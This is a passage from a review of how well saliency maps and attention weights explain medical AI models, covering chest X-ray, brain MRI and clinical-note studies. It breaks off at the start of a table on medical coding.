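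Expert ratings did not reflect these problems. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which ophthalmologists and optometrists rated Guided Backpropagation highly as an explanation.

Commercial software can have the same weakness. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest X-rays in a way that lowered a commercial prototype's AUROC by 8.6% but left its heat maps unchanged. Experts correctly identified the altered images less than 44.8% of the time. A radiologist using the prototype would therefore have been unlikely to notice the problem from either the image or the map.

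### Heat maps against radiologists

The study that introduced CheXlocalize, a set of chest X-rays with radiologists' outlines, compared seven heat map methods with human experts. Two radiologists drew reference outlines for ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or a lung lesion, on a test set of 668 X-rays. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings to show how closely experts agree. The main score was the area an outline shared with the reference outline, divided by the total area the two covered. The second score was how often the hottest point on the map, or the point a radiologist chose as most representative, fell inside the reference outline.

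Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 24% lower than the radiologists', and it hit the target 29% less often. It did worst on small findings and those with complicated shapes. For lung lesions, its overlap was 76% lower. It overlapped the reference more than the radiologists did for only two findings, both of which leave parts of the lung collapsed or filled with fluid. Radiologists often disagree about where such areas end, so their outlines are an uncertain standard for these findings.

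Poor localisation could come from the network, the method, or both. If the network relies on a shortcut, a good method will highlight the shortcut and miss the disease. If the network uses the right region but the method is poor, the map will also miss the disease, and a hospital might reject a sound network. The CheXlocalize team concluded that they could not use their scores to distinguish between these cases.

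The network detected tubes, pacemakers and other devices with an AUROC of 0.969, but the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on a device only 36% of the time. Grad-CAM's grid was probably too coarse to represent a thin tube. The network could have inferred the presence of some devices from other signs that a patient was very ill, but that seems unlikely to produce such a high AUROC.

*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (Sigut, Fumero and colleagues, 2023) leaves the same uncertainty. The study applied nine heat-map methods to 20 networks that detect glaucoma from photographs of the back of the eye. The maps differed from one another and generally did not match the parts of the optic disc that doctors examine. The background was among the areas most often marked as most important. Sigut and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt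 the maps, but the networks may have relied on the background. In Sourget and colleagues' experiment, for example, a glaucoma network learned to use the size of the visible area around the disc.

### What stands out in the image

Researchers can separate the effects of the network from those of the heat-map method by controlling what the network learns. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) did this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs to check a well-known success for heat maps. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues had reported that layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark in a task that involved telling horses from cars, and concluded that the network was relying on the watermark.

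Clark and colleagues made three versions of their dataset. In one, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the label. In another, it appeared on half of each, so it gave no information. The third had no watermarks. The researchers trained 25 networks on each version, using five random starts and five ways of splitting the data. Networks trained with the informative watermark scored 0.923 on similar images but 0.790 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal, which confirms that they had learned to rely on it.

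The researchers then took the same test images with and without the watermark and measured how much of the heat fell on it:

$$\text{relative importance} = \frac{\text{average importance of pixels in the watermarked area}}{\text{average importance of all pixels}}$$

For all five methods, this ratio was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent, whichever dataset the network was trained on. The presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative during training explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark received the most importance in networks trained without watermarks. A simple edge detector produced a similar pattern.

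In a related experiment, Clark and colleagues reversed how brightness was stored, so that dark pixels had high values. The networks classified the images as well as before, but Gradient SHAP and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation now gave the watermark less importance than the rest of the image. These methods seem to respond strongly to raw pixel values, which fits Kindermans and colleagues' finding that changing how an image is stored can change the heat map.

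The experiment does not show that the maps were entirely independent of the networks. Networks that had never seen a watermark did slightly worse when one appeared, so it affected their output, and some heat on it may have been faithful. A network trained with an uninformative watermark may also have to process it to discount it. Clark and colleagues also used only the size of each pixel's score, not its sign, the choice that Sundararajan and Taly had criticised. A signed map might have shown that an informative watermark counted towards "dog". All five methods gave the informative watermark slightly more importance, but the difference was too small for someone looking at a single map to notice.

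The claim that the network has learned to associate a highlighted feature with the label is *contradicted* for these five methods, at least on photographs with the one network design that Clark and colleagues used. They did not test Grad-CAM or medical images, but their results still weaken several claims about X-rays. A metal token or a pacemaker is bright and has sharp edges, so some methods might highlight it even if the network didn't use it. DeGrave and colleagues' conclusion about markers still holds because they swapped the markers and measured the effect. Sourget and colleagues' suggestion that a network used pacemakers depends on the SHAP maps alone, so it is now harder to accept.

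### When the faithfulness score misleads

Researchers often measure faithfulness by removing parts of an image in order of importance. For a deletion score, they divide the image into patches, remove the hottest first, and record the network's confidence as they go:

$$\text{deletion score} = \int_0^1 c(q)\,dq$$

where c(q) is the network's confidence after the removal of a fraction q of the patches. A faithful map should make the confidence drop quickly and so give a low score. An insertion score works the other way round. It starts from an empty image and restores the hottest patches first, so a high score is better.

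The scores depend on what replaces the missing patches. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested this with a network that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or cancer, comparing seven methods on 116 test scans. Because the network was a transformer, which uses attention weights, they could make it skip a patch altogether. They also tried filling patches with the darkest value in the scan, or with dark and bright values far outside the normal range. The table gives deletion scores for three of the methods and for removing patches in random order. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM, and Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights with gradients.

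| Replacement for the patch | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme dark value | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Extreme bright value | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| None (network skips the patch) | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

When patches were filled with the extreme dark value, the heat maps did hardly any better than random order, probably because the network had never seen such patches and lost confidence wherever they appeared. When the network skipped the patches instead, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout did much better than random. A researcher who tested only with black patches could have concluded that no method worked.

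Poolpol and colleagues also stress that the ranking of the methods changed with the replacement, but their results support this less strongly. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout had the two best scores in every version, and the differences between them were within the margin of error. The paper also gives two different deletion scores, 0.412 and 0.445, for another method under what appear to be the same conditions, so small differences in rank are weak evidence.

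Comparing the methods is also complicated because Grad-CAM produces a separate map for each diagnosis, while a map of plain attention weights is the same for all of them. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps across the three diagnoses, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from having a separate map for each diagnosis.

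The network was right only 57% of the time, so the study is a poor guide to how well breast MRI classifiers work. A heat map method can still be faithful to a weak network, but the methods may rank differently on a stronger one. The network's design came from *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), which based its claim of better explainability on one radiologist's judgment of whether maps highlighted the right slice and the core of the lesion. Poolpol and colleagues found that most of the diagnosis-specific methods highlighted the lesion in cancer cases, yet the faithfulness scores of these methods differed considerably.

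### Which methods pass which tests

The table brings together the tests in which researchers changed the network or the way it receives its input.

| Method | Scrambled weights, photographs and digits | Scrambled weights, chest X-rays | Shifted input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Passed | Passed for pneumonia, failed for pneumothorax | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Passed | Passed | Not tested |
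| Guided Backpropagation | Failed on standard tasks, passed on Yona and Greenfeld's | Passed | Passed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Failed | Passed | Not tested |
| Integrated Gradients | Signs changed, shapes often did not | Failed | Depended on the baseline |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Not tested | Not tested | Failed |
| XRAI | Not tested | Failed | Not tested |

Grad-CAM has the best record here, and it also did well in the breast MRI study. That matters because medical researchers still use it often, according to *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a 2026 systematic review. But it failed the randomisation test on arm X-rays. Its maps are also coarse, and a good deletion score does not make up for this, because removing a patch removes everything in it.

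Passing the randomisation test shows only that a method's maps differ between a trained network and a scrambled one. An auditor usually has to tell two trained networks apart, such as one that uses the collapsed lung and one that uses the drain. A method could pass the test and still produce much the same map for both networks, or fail to reveal either network's errors.

Yona and Greenfeld's pictures with two objects and Clark and colleagues' watermarks come closer to the auditor's problem, but their results differ. In Yona and Greenfeld's examples, the maps highlighted the object that determined the label, while Clark and colleagues' maps highlighted the watermark whether or not it was informative. The two teams mostly tested different methods, and the tasks differed too, since a watermark that covers part of an animal is harder to ignore than a separate object. Clark and colleagues' evidence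 is more systematic, because they measured the effect over whole test sets and many networks. Until a method has passed a test like theirs on the relevant kind of image, a highlighted marker is a reason to edit the image and rerun the network, but does not by itself show what the network learned.

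## Brain scans: does a map that matches known anatomy confirm the model?

When researchers train a network to tell the MRI scans of Alzheimer's patients from those of healthy people, the heat map often highlights the hippocampus, a structure in the temporal lobe that is important for memory. A doctor would expect this, because Alzheimer's kills brain cells and the hippocampus is one place where the loss shows on a scan. But the match alone doesn't show that the network has learned to recognise the disease.

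A map that matches known anatomy is good evidence for the model only if a network that worked in some other way would probably have produced a different map. Agreement between studies doesn't show that it would have. A review, *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, notes that three studies all identified the hippocampus and other parts of the temporal lobe as important. But much of this research uses scans from one source, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), and two studies in the review each used 344 people from it.

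### Two studies that found a match

Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining deep neural network decisions*, trained a network on ADNI scans of 193 patients and 151 healthy people, many of whom had several scans. It classified 88% of the test scans correctly. The researchers used an atlas to divide the brain into regions and compared the heatmap values in each region between patients and healthy people. With layer-wise relevance propagation, the difference was largest in parts of the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus and the neighbouring amygdala, but also two areas that process sound and speech.

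Their best evidence is that, among correctly classified patients, the heatmaps assigned more relevance to the hippocampus when it was smaller (r = −0.56). A method that highlighted the hippocampus equally in everyone could not produce this correlation. However, layer-wise relevance propagation divides the network's score among the parts of the scan, so a higher score means more total relevance. Patients with advanced disease may have both higher scores and smaller hippocampi, which could create some of the correlation even if the network relied mainly on other regions.

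The researchers also tried Guided Backpropagation. Its maps, too, mostly highlighted regions that Alzheimer's disease damages, but they looked much the same for patients and healthy people, and the heat in the hippocampus had no clear relationship with the size of the hippocampus (r = 0.10). A map can therefore match the anatomy without showing why the network called one person ill and another healthy. A match is also easy to get, because the disease affects parts of the temporal, frontal and parietal lobes. In one patient most of the heat was in the temporal lobe, and in another much of it was in the frontal lobe. Böhle and colleagues suggest that such differences might reflect subtypes of the disease, but the differences could also come from the network or the method.

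They acknowledge that they had no correct map for comparison, and that heat on the hippocampus does not show whether the network responded to its size, its shape or something else. They recommend removing the regions that seem important and retraining the network. Nobody seems to have published that experiment for this network, so the claim that it used the hippocampus was *never retested* by intervention.

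Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns*, replaced the judgement by eye with a measurement. They combined 77 earlier studies, covering 3,817 people outside ADNI, into one map of where the disease shrinks the brain. They then trained a network on scans of 502 ADNI participants, which reached 87% accuracy, and averaged its heat maps over all of them. To compare the two, they used the Dice score:

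$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|H \cap M|}{|H| + |M|}$$

Here H is the highlighted area, M is the area from the earlier studies, and the bars stand for volume. The score is 1 if the areas coincide and 0 if they do not overlap. Integrated Gradients scored 0.550, Guided Grad-CAM 0.540 and layer-wise relevance propagation 0.502. The weights of a simple linear classifier scored 0.479.

Each of these scores is the best from 850 versions of a map. Wang and colleagues blurred each map by 16 different amounts, kept an unblurred copy, applied 50 thresholds to each, and compared every result with the reference. They varied the blurring because the reference map contains an unknown amount of it, but picking the best of 850 versions inflates the score. They had also removed the skull, the white matter and the fluid-filled spaces from every scan, which left few wrong places for a map to highlight. They did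 not include a map from an untrained network, which would have shown how much overlap to expect from the images alone.

They did run a test with a known answer. They made 10,000 images from the scans of 250 healthy people and brightened the hippocampus in half of them, so that a network had to use it. The three methods' best overlap with the hippocampus was between 0.76 and 0.80, but between 0.58 and 0.70 when all the images were made from a single person's scan. The methods can evidently find the hippocampus when it is the only thing that matters. But Clark and colleagues, who showed that heat maps highlight watermarks whether or not the watermarks are informative, warn that artificial lesions may stand out and make explanation methods look better than they are, and a brightened hippocampus has the same problem. In real patients, many regions also change together, and a network can use any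 of them.

### Scans reduced to silhouettes

A classifier could be relying on the shape of the whole brain instead of the hippocampus. In *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning* (2022), an earlier study of Alzheimer's classifiers, Tinauer, Heber and colleagues found heat maps that highlighted features outside the brain. Researchers often prevent this with software that erases the skull and everything else around the brain, but this leaves a sharp edge against a black background.

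Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, tested what networks can learn from that edge. They took 990 ADNI scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex, and made eight versions of each scan, four showing the whole head and four only the brain. In each set of four, one version kept the original shades of grey and the other three were black-and-white silhouettes made with different brightness thresholds.

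A silhouette removes the texture of the brain tissue and keeps only shapes. The low threshold preserves most of the tissue as a solid form. The medium threshold reveals the ventricles, fluid-filled spaces that grow as the brain shrinks, and the high threshold also captures features of the hippocampus. The researchers trained a network on each version up to 30 times, using ten data splits and three random starts. The table gives the average accuracy.

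| Version of the scan | Whole head | Skull removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original greys | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Silhouette, low threshold | about 63% | 78.1% |
| Silhouette, medium threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Silhouette, high threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Removing the skull raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, and then removing the texture lowered it by at most 3.5 points. Even with the low-threshold silhouette, which shows little inside the brain, accuracy was 78%. A network can therefore classify these scans fairly well without seeing the hippocampus clearly, so its accuracy is not evidence that it has learned about the hippocampus or tissue texture. Texture may still help slightly, since each test set had only about 300 scans and the statistical tests could easily have missed a small difference.

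Tinauer and colleagues call this shortcut learning, which is harder to establish because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain and so changes its outline. The researchers had warped every scan to fit a standard brain, but this removes only some differences in shape. The remaining outline could reflect real shrinkage, errors made by the skull-removal software, or both, and the accuracy figures can't separate these. The researchers also describe brain volume as a well-established feature. In Petersen, Feragen and colleagues' *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging* (2022), a simple model based on hand-picked brain volumes did better on ADNI scans than a network that received the whole image. A network that relies on volume may be using much the same information as a doctor.

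The whole-head silhouettes also complicate the claim. With the high threshold, the network reached 78.0% on them even though they still included the skull. The artificial edge is therefore not essential, and the network may do better when the brain's shape stands out clearly. Some of the ten-point gain could also come from the network's design, which the researchers had tuned on scans without skulls.

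Like the experiments that hid the lungs in chest X-rays, this one does not show what a network trained on ordinary images uses. The researchers compared heat maps to find out. Maps from the three silhouette networks trained on images without the skull had correlations of 0.51 to 0.58 with the map from the corresponding grey scans, while the whole-head maps reached at most 0.23. But the hottest areas shared only 15% to 17% of their combined volume, and layer-wise relevance propagation may highlight sharp edges regardless of what the network has learned. A more direct test would change the texture of scans while keeping the outline, and measure how much the output of a network trained on ordinary scans changes.

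Results across the training runs supported the claim that networks can do without texture, but all the networks had the same small architecture and were trained on ADNI scans. The claim that they use a shortcut was never retested.

### The same network, trained again

If a map that matches anatomy shows what a network learns from these scans, retraining the network should give a similar map. Eitel and Ritter (2019) checked this in *Testing the robustness of attribution methods for convolutional neural networks*. Both had worked on the study by Böhle and colleagues, and they used the same number of ADNI scans and an almost identical network. They trained it ten times with the same settings, changing only the random initial weights and the order of the images. Accuracy ranged from 83% to 90%.

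They averaged the Guided Backpropagation maps of correctly identified patients for each network. Four of the ten maps seemed to highlight the hippocampus and three did not. Almost all highlighted the edges of the brain, and some strongly highlighted the cerebellum, at the back of the head. Maps from the other methods varied similarly. A team that had trained only one network could have reported a map that highlighted the hippocampus or one that did not, depending on chance.

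Eitel and Ritter also listed the ten hottest regions for each network and counted how many each pair of networks shared. They ranked the regions in three ways: by total heat, by heat per unit of volume, and by heat in patients relative to healthy people.

| Method | Total heat | Heat per volume | Relative to healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 97% | 88% | 78% |
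| Guided Backpropagation | 97% | 81% | 69% |
| Covering part of the scan | 85% | 74% | 68% |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 73% | 69% | 46% |

Large regions such as the white matter and the cerebellum collect the most heat simply because they are large, so the 97% figures are less reassuring than they look. The comparison with healthy people is more informative about Alzheimer's disease, but the networks agreed least on that measure. Böhle and colleagues had used the same measure when they found the hippocampus to be prominent.

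Eitel and Ritter prefer methods whose maps agree across training runs. This agreement is useful to someone looking for signs of the disease, but faithful maps should differ if the networks from different runs rely on different regions. Guided Backpropagation may be consistent partly because it mainly traces edges.

Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues got the same mixed result with a different method. They looked for the smallest region of a patient's scan that they had to "de-atrophy", by raising its grey-matter values, before the network classified the patient as healthy. *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks* reports that these regions fitted what is known about Alzheimer's disease. But retraining the network changed the map without changing the network's performance, as *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) describes. So networks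 can rely on different regions while their maps all look anatomically reasonable.

*Understanding the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Biomarker Research* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the most negative result. The researchers used a different dataset, OASIS-3, with 166 patients and 512 healthy people, and trained ten networks from different random starts. None of the six heat-map methods they tested scored above 0.5 for reliability across the networks, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. However, the networks' accuracy was only 75%, about what a model would score by calling everyone in the dataset healthy. The maps may have varied because the networks had not learned much. The result is a reason to distrust maps from weak networks, but it is less evidence against maps from networks that classify Alzheimer's scans well.

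Training on much more data may make the maps steadier. In *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning*, Abrol, Fu and colleagues (2021) used scans of 12,314 people from UK Biobank, a large health study. They trained networks to sort people into ten groups by age and sex, and did this 20 times, each time with a new draw of 10,000 training scans. Each brain region's share of the heat generally stayed within a narrow range, apart from a few unusual runs. Two mapping methods, one based on gradients and one on covering parts of the brain, also gave closely matching results for which regions mattered (r = 0.92).

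This is the best evidence that heat maps of brain scans can be stable, but some of the stability comes from the design. Any two training sets shared about 81% of their scans, and the 0.92 figure compares averages over all 20 runs, which hides differences between individual networks. The participants had no diagnosed mental illness, and the task did not involve Alzheimer's disease. Few Alzheimer's studies have anything close to 10,000 training scans.

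The age and sex maps also weaken the original inference. When Abrol and colleagues trained networks to predict age, the hippocampus was among the highlighted regions, presumably because it changes in normal ageing too. A highlighted hippocampus is therefore not specific to Alzheimer's disease, even if the network does use that region. The claim that Alzheimer's networks rely on the hippocampus *held in part*. The hippocampus is highlighted in many maps and in averages over several networks, but not in every network trained on the same data.

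### A large weight on an uninformative region

Even a stable and faithful map can mislead someone who wants to learn about the disease. A model may depend on a region that carries no information about the disease, because that region helps remove noise from another. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives a simple example with two measurements.

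Suppose that a disease raises the brightness of region 1 by one unit and leaves region 2 unchanged. The scanner also adds the same random amount of brightness to both regions, which differs from person to person. Four people might have these values:

| Person | Added by the disease | Added by the scanner | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 1 minus region 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
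| Healthy | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Patient | 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

Region 2 has the same values in both groups, so it cannot be used alone to tell who is ill. Region 1 alone is not enough either, since one healthy person has a higher value than one of the patients. Subtracting region 2 from region 1 identifies everyone correctly. The model's weights are +1 and −1, so a map of their sizes would colour both regions equally.

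The uninformative feature can even get the larger weight. In another example, Haufe and colleagues simulated two groups that differed only in the first of two measurements, x₁. The correlation with the group was 0.83 for x₁ and 0.04 for x₂. The best linear classifier used x₁ + 2x₂, which raised the correlation to 0.92. The noise in x₂ had a variance of 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30 with the noise in x₁, so adding x₂ twice cancelled much of the noise.

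For linear models there is a remedy, which is to look at how each measurement varies with the model's output instead of at its weight. For x₂ in this example, the covariance is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(x_2,\; x_1 + 2x_2) = -0.30 + 2 \times 0.15 = 0$$

which correctly shows that x₂ carries no information about the group. This also changes how to read the comparison by Wang and colleagues. The weights of their linear classifier overlapped least with the known anatomy, but a good linear classifier may need large weights elsewhere, so the low overlap does not show that it had learned the disease badly.

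Neural networks can use suppressors too. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists methods that assign importance to suppressors, including gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. In its medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model may need a patient's age to judge whether the pressure is unusual. A brain network could use head size in the same way, since a small hippocampus is less unusual in a small head.

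Doctors could therefore reject a sound model because its map highlights a region that has nothing to do with the disease. They could also mistake a suppressor for a shortcut. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) points out that explanation methods do not distinguish suppressors from confounders, which influence both the scan and the diagnosis and therefore predict the label. A highlighted area outside the brain might mean that a network has learned to recognise the scanners used for patients, or that it is correcting for differences in brightness. The examples prove that suppressors can mislead, but they do not show how often this happens in Alzheimer's networks.

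An intervention test does not solve this problem. Hiller, Bader and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Fidelity of Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, altered Alzheimer's scans in the places that heat maps highlighted. The network's predicted probability of Alzheimer's disease fell fastest when the heat maps came from Integrated Gradients or DeepLift, a method that compares the scan with a reference image. This supports the claim that the highlighted places affect the network's output. But changing region 2 in the example above would also change the output, even though region 2 has no connection with the disease.

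Tests that use a known target can lead to the opposite mistake. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025), a benchmark that found systematic failures in common tools, counts strong heat more than 2 cm outside the target region as a false positive. If the network uses a suppressor there, the heat correctly shows what the network uses, even though it is outside the target. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) aims to reduce this kind of heat, which would make maps more useful for studying a disease but could also make them omit some of what the model uses.

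The problem matters most for discovery. Böhle and colleagues hoped heat maps might reveal unknown signs of Alzheimer's disease, but a new region on a map could be a suppressor. To rule this out, researchers have to compare measurements of the region in patients and healthy people, as the 77 studies behind Wang and colleagues' reference map did.

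## Do attention weights explain predictions from medical records and scans?

When a network puts most of its attention weight on one word in a patient's notes, that word may not be the reason for the diagnosis. Attention weights seem more trustworthy than heat maps because the network uses them to make its prediction. Researchers usually calculate a heat map afterwards, so it can misrepresent what the network did.

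### Weights as reasons

By 2021, attention models were in routine use for predicting heart failure, sepsis and deaths in intensive care, according to the survey *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (2021). The best known is RETAIN. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) designed it to be interpretable to doctors and as accurate as a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time. They used records of 3,884 patients who developed heart failure and 28,903 who did not, covering diagnoses, drugs and procedures from the previous 18 months. RETAIN and an ordinary recurrent network both had an AUROC of 0.871, compared with 0.790 for logistic regression, a traditional interpretable model.

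RETAIN gives each visit j a weight αⱼ, and uses a second set of weights, βⱼ, to adjust the information within the visit. The contribution of medical code k in that visit is

$$\omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j\, W(\beta_j \odot e_k)\, x_{j,k}$$

where x is 1 if the code appears in the visit, e is a list of numbers that represents the code, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and W turns the result into a score. Apart from a constant, the contributions add up to the model's score for heart failure. The visit weight α alone shows which visit mattered but not why.

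Choi and colleagues illustrated the explanations with one patient, who had skin problems and later several heart conditions. The skin codes contributed little to the prediction, and the heart codes contributed a lot. When the researchers added two heart drugs to the record, the drugs made negative contributions and the predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 21.7%. They took this to suggest that proper medication can lower a patient's risk. But because they changed only the record, the result is evidence of how the model responds to those drugs being listed, not of whether taking them lowers risk.

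The formula also holds the attention weights fixed. RETAIN calculates those weights from the whole sequence of visits, so deleting a skin code could change the weight on a later heart visit. A code's contribution is therefore not the same as how much the prediction would change without that code. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two across many patients, so the claim that RETAIN's contributions identify the influential codes was *never retested*.

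### Different weights, same prediction

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested attention weights on a range of language tasks. Two were clinical and used discharge summaries from MIMIC, a public collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. One task was to recognise patients with a billing code for diabetes, and the other was to tell chronic from acute anaemia. The summaries averaged about 2,000 words.

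Their main network was recurrent and processed the text in both directions. It produced a list of numbers hₜ, called a hidden state, for each word t, and predicted the probability

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_{t} \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

where the attention weights αₜ add up to 1, θ is a list of learned weights, and σ converts the score to a probability. The hidden state for a word can contain information from any other word in the summary. In the extreme case where every hidden state led to the same score, the attention weights would make no difference at all.

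Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with the gradient for each word. The rank correlation was 0.42 to 0.43 for anaemia, 0.47 for summaries without diabetes and 0.38 for those with it. Deleting one word at a time and measuring the change in the prediction gave similar correlations. In a simpler network, whose hidden states did not mix information between words, the correlation with gradients rose to 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anaemia. This supports their suspicion that the mixing weakens the correlation.

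Next they shuffled each summary's attention weights 100 times, leaving the hidden states alone. Across the tasks, the prediction often barely changed, even when a single word had held much of the weight. They also searched for the most different set of weights α̃ that would keep the prediction almost the same:

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{while} \quad |\hat{y}(\tilde\alpha) - \hat{y}(\alpha)| \le 0.01$$

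The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between two sets of attention weights is 0 if they are identical and about 0.69 if they fall on entirely different words. For many texts, the search found alternative weights with a JSD close to that maximum. A doctor shown the alternative weights would have seen different words highlighted for the same prediction.

Summaries that the network classified as showing diabetes were an exception. Shuffling their weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search could not move the weights far. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words are very reliable signs of diabetes, and the prediction drops when those words get less attention. Summaries of patients without diabetes may contain no particular word that shows its absence, so many sets of weights would work equally well. The correlation with gradients showed no such exception, perhaps because it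 depends on the ranking of all 2,000 or so words, so a few decisive ones hardly affect it.

### Retraining the network to disagree

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had replaced the attention weights separately for each text, using alternatives that no actual network had produced. A network calculates these weights with components trained together with the rest of the network. Wiegreffe and Pinter repeated the clinical tasks with stricter controls.

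Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether attention mattered by training networks that had to give every word equal weight. They scored the networks with F1, which combines the share of real cases a network finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia. Equal weights made almost no difference on two sets of news articles, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped those tasks.

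Wiegreffe and Pinter then retrained the ordinary network from eight random starts. For summaries of patients without diabetes, the attention weights already varied a good deal between runs, so the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found there are less surprising. This supports Wiegreffe and Pinter's criticism of the experiment, but, as with the brain scans, it also makes the explanations weaker evidence about the disease.

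The strictest test was to train a second network, an adversary, to imitate the original's predictions with different attention weights. For each text, the training minimised

$$|\hat{y}_a - \hat{y}_b| - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where a is the adversary, b is the original, KL is another measure of how far apart the weights are, and a larger λ pushes them further apart. Such networks exist. For diabetes, one adversary matched the original's F1 of 0.775, and its predictions differed by only 1.5 percentage points on average, but its weights had a JSD of 0.409 from the original's. For anaemia the JSD was 0.481, with an F1 of 0.942. These distances are well short of the maximum, and summaries with diabetes were again the hardest to manipulate. Jain and Wallace's claim that very different weights can support the same prediction therefore *held in part*.

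Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the weights were useful to another network. They trained a simple network that processed each word without using its neighbours, and supplied its attention weights from outside. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 |
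| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 |

For diabetes, the original weights helped the simple network much more than the adversary's did. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as a sign that the original network had learned something meaningful. But this test used a more extreme adversary with an F1 of only 0.690, so its weights may have helped less because the adversary itself was a worse network. The film reviews are cleaner evidence because the adversary there was as accurate as the original, yet its weights gave the simple network an F1 of only 0.700, against 0.905 with the original weights. For anaemia, the adversary's weights worked as well as the original's.

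This result shows that attention weights can pick out words that are informative about the label in the data, since a different network benefited from the weights. It does not show that the original network's predictions depended on those words.

### What would count as an explanation

Both teams conceded substantial points. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the weak correlations with gradients convincing. They also agreed that their adversaries should worry anyone who treats attention as the one faithful account of a prediction. Jain and Wallace accepted that gradients are not a ground truth, that unimportant words may have lowered the correlations, and that a network might be very unlikely to produce the alternative weights. All four later co-wrote *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020).

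Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "explanation". For Jain and Wallace, an explanation has to identify the words responsible for the prediction, so two conflicting sets of weights cannot both be right. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention provides one possible explanation and that there may be others. They argue that if an explanation only needs to be plausible, alternatives do not count against it, and researchers should ask people to judge how plausible it is. But they accept that alternatives matter if the explanation is supposed to be faithful.

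A hospital checking whether a model relies on shortcuts needs a faithful explanation, so Jain and Wallace's standard is the relevant one. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants a faithful explanation would choose attention weights over methods designed to measure each word's importance. Researchers working on medical coding later compared the two.

### Evidence for medical codes

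Hospitals assign standard codes to each patient's diagnoses and procedures, mainly for billing and statistics. Software can suggest codes from the notes, and a human coder can check a suggestion faster if the software highlights the supporting words. *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Borgholt and colleagues, 2024) found that most earlier studies had used attention weights to find these words without comparing them with other methods, and that none had tested whether the weights accurately reflected how the model made its predictions.

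Edin and colleagues trained a leading coding network ten times on MIMIC discharge summaries. They compared the highlighted words with evidence that human coders had marked in 61 test summaries. They also tried an earlier team's method of training the network to put its attention weights on the marked evidence. The table gives the mean F1 score for the overlap, in per cent, and the standard deviation across the ten runs.

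| Method | Ordinary network | Network trained on marked evidence |
|---|---|---|
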